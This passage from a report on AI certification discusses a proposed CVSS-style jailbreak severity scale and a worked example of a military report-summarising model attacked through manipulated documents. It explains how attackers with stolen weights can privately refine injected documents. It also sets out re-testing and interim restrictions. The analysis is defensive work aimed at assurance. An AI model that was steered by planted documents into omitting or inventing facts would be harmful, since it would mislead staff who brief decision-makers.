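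| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the scorer may raise the provisional level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single output dangerous enough to need a response, a weakness that will take a long time to patch, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with other unpatched ones. The first reason corrects a flaw in adding scores, which would otherwise rank a narrow, secret jailbreak that greatly helps experts below a public one that helps them only a little.

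Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomes Anthropic's draft proposal as a sign that AI developers have reached a conclusion that specialists in software flaws reached years ago. Anthropic modelled the proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which those specialists use.

A CJS level depends on when it is assigned. Anthropic gives the example of a hypothetical model that someone jailbreaks into finding Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, this would have been a serious finding. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output scores zero. The severity of a frozen model's bypass can therefore fall while the model's capabilities stay the same or rise with better elicitation. Severity can also rise suddenly if someone publishes a secret technique. A certifier should date every score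 and update it at each re-test.

If Anthropic's account is accurate, the Amazon bypass would score at or near zero for capability gain and would rate as low or not severe on the scale. That result does not independently support Anthropic's position in June, because the company drafted the scale after the dispute and chose to measure gain against other available tools. A government might reasonably also want to know how close the bypass came to the capabilities the filters are meant to protect.

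The choice of scorer matters as much as the criteria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the draft but say developers have an incentive to understate severity because a successful universal jailbreak damages their reputation. Even FAR.AI finds that developers dispute its severity ratings and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish criteria detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and ideally to let people who report jailbreaks appeal to an independent expert. A developer would need its leadership's approval to overrule the expert and would have to count the case in published statistics. They also want severity scales for other catastrophic risks, since the CJS covers only cybersecurity.

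By November the effort had moved to an industry body. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on November 10 that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria overlap with Anthropic's. In June the forum's six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to testimony to Congress by its executive director, Meserole (2026). SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break in FAR.AI's test, was not a member.

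The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking capabilities in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It decided not to publish the framework, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), so a certifier can't look up the level of risk at which the government would step in again.

Until there is an agreed standard, a certifier can write its own response levels into the certification. It might require the developer to patch a medium-level bypass within a month and submit to new red-teaming. For a high-level bypass, it might require the developer to suspend public access within a day of confirming it. The certifier should also name an outside scorer in advance, so that nobody has to choose one during a dispute.

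## A worked example: a fixed model in a closed military system

Suppose a military headquarters runs a frozen language model on a network with no connection to the internet. Reports arrive all day from other units, allied governments and the press, and the model summarises them for staff who support nuclear command. The model has no part in launch decisions, and its certification forbids citing its summaries as evidence in them. Staff can always open the original report. The headquarters, the model and its test results are invented, but the US defence rules discussed below are real.

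A summary that leaves out a warning, or describes an exercise as a real deployment, can still do damage if the error enters a briefing and reaches somebody who makes decisions. The certification's main claim is therefore that the model stays reliable under hostile input.

### Which new methods matter on a closed network

Public jailbreaks matter less here than on a commercial service, because outsiders can't send the model prompts and the staff have little use for the help that jailbreaks unlock. A new scaffold built by outsiders can't be used with the model unless the headquarters installs it, which would be a change to the product.

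In a report on testing AI for the US Air Force, the National Academies write that the most likely risks come from cyber access to an AI component's data, model, software or output. They recommend that testers attack the AI component itself in addition to running the usual cybersecurity tests.

The easiest way to attack the summariser is probably with a manipulated document. The network must import reports to be useful, so an attacker only has to write one that somebody will import. Isolation still helps, because the attacker never sees the summary and can't tell which attempts worked. If 1% of manipulated documents succeed, an attacker who plants 20 of them has an 18% chance of at least one success.

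A stolen copy of the weights removes much of that protection. The thief can try hundreds of documents in private and send only the few that work. Most of those should also work on the real system if its prompts and settings are similar to the thief's. If the headquarters built its system on a model that anyone can download, an attacker is in nearly the same position from the first day, so the certifier should ask where the weights came from.

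An insider may know the prompts and settings, and could copy the weights or plant a document that seems to come from a trusted source. Better elicitation and attack methods make such an insider more dangerous even if the model hasn't changed.

### From no failures to fifteen

At certification, a red team writes 300 manipulated documents for the model to summarize. A failure is a summary that omits, reverses or invents an important fact because of the manipulation. Two analysts who have read the originals judge each summary. They find no failures, so by the rule of three the failure rate is at most about 1%. This is below the 2% limit, so the certifier approves the model for 12 months.

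The limit applies only to attackers who can't test their attacks on the model beforehand. Someone with a stolen copy can find manipulated documents that work and send only those, so a low average rate gives little protection against them. The certification should state this condition and lapse if the weights leak.

A year later a new team confirms the fingerprint of the weights, runs the original 300 documents again, and still finds no failures. The team then writes 300 new documents using methods published since the first test, and 15 of them succeed, a failure rate of 5% (95% confidence interval roughly 3% to 8%). If the true rate were 2%, 15 or more successes would occur in only about one such test in a thousand. The claim is false for current methods, although the model has not changed and still passes the old test.

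With five failures, the estimate would have been 1.7%, which is under the limit, but the 95% upper bound would have been about 3.5%. The certifier could not have confirmed the claim on that evidence and would have needed more documents.

### The decision and the interim restrictions

The certifier can't confirm the certification, but it doesn't have to withdraw it if the headquarters can repair the system or use it more narrowly in the meantime. Switching the model off completely would do little harm on a quiet day, since the staff can read the original reports, but it would do more harm in a crisis, when reports arrive faster than people can read them. The certifier therefore suspends the most exposed use and restricts the rest.

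| Source of the report | What the model may do until a repair passes |
|---|---|
| Press, allied governments and other outside sources | Nothing; staff read the originals |
| Other military units | Summarise, but a member of staff compares every summary with the original |
| Named authors inside the headquarters | Summarise, with the same comparison for anything that goes into a briefing |

At the upper end of the confidence interval, 8% of manipulated documents produce a bad summary, so staff making the comparison would have to catch at least three-quarters of those summaries to stay within the 2% limit. The certifier can measure how many they catch by slipping manipulated documents into an exercise, preferably a busy one, because people who have seen hundreds of good summaries may stop checking carefully. The restrictions give less protection against an insider, who can write under a trusted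 name.

To repair the system, the developer might add a filter that screens documents before the model reads them, without changing the certified weights. Blocking the 15 documents that succeeded would show very little about adapted attacks, so a fresh team should study the filter and write 300 new documents against it. The system passes with at most one failure, because one failure gives an upper bound of about 1.6% and two give 2.1%, just over the limit.

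### The new expiry date

The first certification lasted 12 months, which turned out to be too long. Over that time the measured failure rate rose from at most 1% to about 5%, or at least 2.3 doublings. The rate doubled roughly every five months if it started at 1%, and faster if it started lower.

Suppose the repaired system has no failures in 300 documents. Its bound is again 1%, one doubling below the limit, so the margin calculation gives an expiry date five months away. If a re-test takes two months, it has to start in month three. With no failures in a larger test of 600 documents, the bound falls to 0.5%, two doublings below the limit, and the certification can last ten months. The certifier chooses the larger test and schedules the next re-test to start in month eight.

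This rate comes from one pair of tests, and it holds only if the second team used methods that did not exist when the first team tested the model. The certifier should check when each successful method became public, because methods that the first team missed don't count as progress. The certification also lists triggers for an earlier re-test, such as a published method that defeats a comparable model or any sign that someone has copied the weights.

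### What the vetting of people in nuclear posts can teach

The US military already has a procedure for deciding whom to trust near nuclear weapons and the systems that control them. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual last amended in 2022, combines continuous evaluation with formal review. Before certifying someone, an official reviews their background investigation, personnel file and health records, and interviews them. Drug tests are mandatory. People in designated command and control posts must also take random polygraph tests, a rule that ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) describes as current.

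Once somebody is in post, the certifying official has to observe their behaviour frequently and consistently. Members of the programme must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. If a person's duties make routine observation impossible, the official has to become equally confident by other means, such as extra interviews and checks of police or credit records.

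Investigators also formally reinvestigate each person every five years, and the certifying official can ask for a new investigation sooner if significant derogatory information comes to light. The official can suspend someone for up to three months, and extend the suspension in three-month steps to a maximum of a year. To decertify someone, the official must give written reasons within 15 working days, and a second official reviews every case. A decertified person can return only if the original problem no longer exists, and must repeat the initial screening.

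An AI certifier could borrow several of these rules. A suspension that expires unless someone renews it is less likely to become an unexplained withdrawal. A second reviewer makes it harder for one official to keep a convenient model in service. Full screening before reinstatement is consistent with the argument for testing a repaired system afresh.

But vetting looks for changes in the person, such as debt, illness, drinking or a new loyalty, and the summariser has not changed. The malicious documents that worked in month 12 would probably have worked in month one, if anybody had known how to write them. A supervisor could have watched its ordinary work all year and seen nothing wrong, which is also why clean usage logs can't replace a re-test. Other people have since learned how to manipulate it, so the counterpart of "derogatory information" is news about attacks on similar models.

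Copies of a model also share weaknesses in a way that people don't. The manual lets some people start work on an interim certification while their investigation continues, but it forbids pairing two of them in a two-person team. Using a second copy of the summariser to check the first at a headquarters would be riskier than such a pairing, because a document that fools one copy will probably fool the other.

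### How US defence rules renew an authorisation

The nearest thing to a certification for a real system of this kind is an "authorization to operate". The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) requires one before any defence system, even a stand-alone one, starts work. A government official, called the authorising official, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For nuclear command, control and communications systems that the Joint Staff has identified, that official is the commander of US Strategic Command. A tool that only summarises reports for support staff may not be one of those systems, and a different official would then decide.

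The framework sets no fixed term for an authorisation. According to Carnegie Mellon University (2023), an authorisation usually lasts three years, assuming nothing major changes in the system's cybersecurity. The program manager must oversee reviews, testing and assessment at least once a year, and the authorising official can downgrade or revoke the authorisation at any time if the risk warrants it. The official's decisions must take account of the best available intelligence on cyber threats. The framework also allows an authorisation with conditions, which would suit the interim restrictions on the summariser.

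An official who learns of the 15 failures therefore has all the power needed to act, but the framework does not oblige anyone to look for them. It has no separate rule for AI, and it does not require re-testing an unchanged system when a new attack method appears. An annual review could confirm that passwords, access limits and logging all work without anyone writing a manipulated document. More detailed instructions are on a website that requires defence credentials, so outsiders can't check whether those instructions fill the gap.

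The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) covers threats to AI systems in use, including data poisoning and adversarial data manipulation. A model doesn't get its own authorisation. Testers assess it as a component, and the results go into the file for the system that runs it. The guide takes its threat lists from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI that the non-profit MITRE keeps up to date, so new methods could reach defence testers through that catalogue. But the guide is mostly advice, and each part of the department can choose how to meet the underlying requirements. It also gives no "one-size-fits-all answer" on how much evidence is enough.

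Two passages in the guide could lead an official to opposite conclusions after a failed re-test. The guide says that when a team adds a model to an approved system, a change in "risk posture" should lead to a new authorisation. It doesn't discuss a rise from 1% to 5%, but treating that the same way would be reasonable. The guide also says that authorising officials are not responsible for a model's performance, even though performance figures should inform their decisions. A summary that goes wrong because of a planted document is a failure of both performance and security, so a headquarters should decide in advance who must respond.

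The clearest rules on re-testing AI are in the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), but they don't apply to the summariser. The manual excludes generative AI, the category that includes language models, until testing procedures for it mature. For the systems it does cover, the manual requires program managers to set criteria that will trigger new tests after a system enters service. Test plans must list the measures that testers will need to evaluate again as the system and the threats to it change. Testers must also keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. These rules would be useful here, and a certifier can still adopt them voluntarily.

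The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing AI systems during development. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reports a newer manual on developmental cyber testing for all the department's systems. A program office should check both the guidebook and the manual before it writes its own re-test rule.

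In a memo on continuous authorisation, the Department of Defense (2022) acknowledged that its process concentrated on obtaining authorisations and fell short on monitoring risk afterwards. In September 2025 it announced a new process that, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*, replaces the older framework and emphasises automation and continuous monitoring more. The department's official chart, *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, ends with an operations phase that corresponds to the old monitoring step. The new process may shorten the time between a real attack and the response, but the summariser would still need re-tests.

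### The dilemma of isolation

The closed network makes the summariser harder for attackers to reach, but it also keeps out patches and most of the people who could test the model. Suppose it takes two months for someone to notice a new method and bring it into the network, two months to test the model, one to build a filter, and one to get the filter approved. The filter is then ready six months after the method became public. At the rate of increase in this example, the model's failure rate has more than doubled by then.

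Approval alone can take a long time. *Outpaced*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the authorisation process as a major barrier to delivering secure systems quickly, despite decades of attempted reform. An official could shorten the wait for urgent filter updates by approving a procedure for them at the start, as the EU's Common Criteria scheme allows for patches.

Connecting the live network to the internet would speed up repairs, but it would also let attackers see what their documents achieve. A safer arrangement is a second closed network with the same weights, prompts and filters, but with invented reports instead of real ones. Cleared testers can bring new methods into it every month without touching the live system. But the second network holds another copy of the weights that could be stolen, so it needs the same protection as the first, which limits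 how many outside researchers can use it.

If the summariser was built from a public model, outside researchers can test that model without clearance. Their results won't transfer exactly, because the headquarters may have fine-tuned its version and will have written its own prompts. A method that defeats the public model is still a good reason to start a re-test on the second network, but if the method fails, that is weak evidence that the headquarters' version is safe.

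The delay is easier to accept for this model than for one that people couldn't do without. The headquarters can't install a filter until someone has built, tested and approved it, but it can tell the staff the same day to stop using the summaries and read the original reports. The certifier should make sure that the staff practise working this way and that there are enough of them to keep up.
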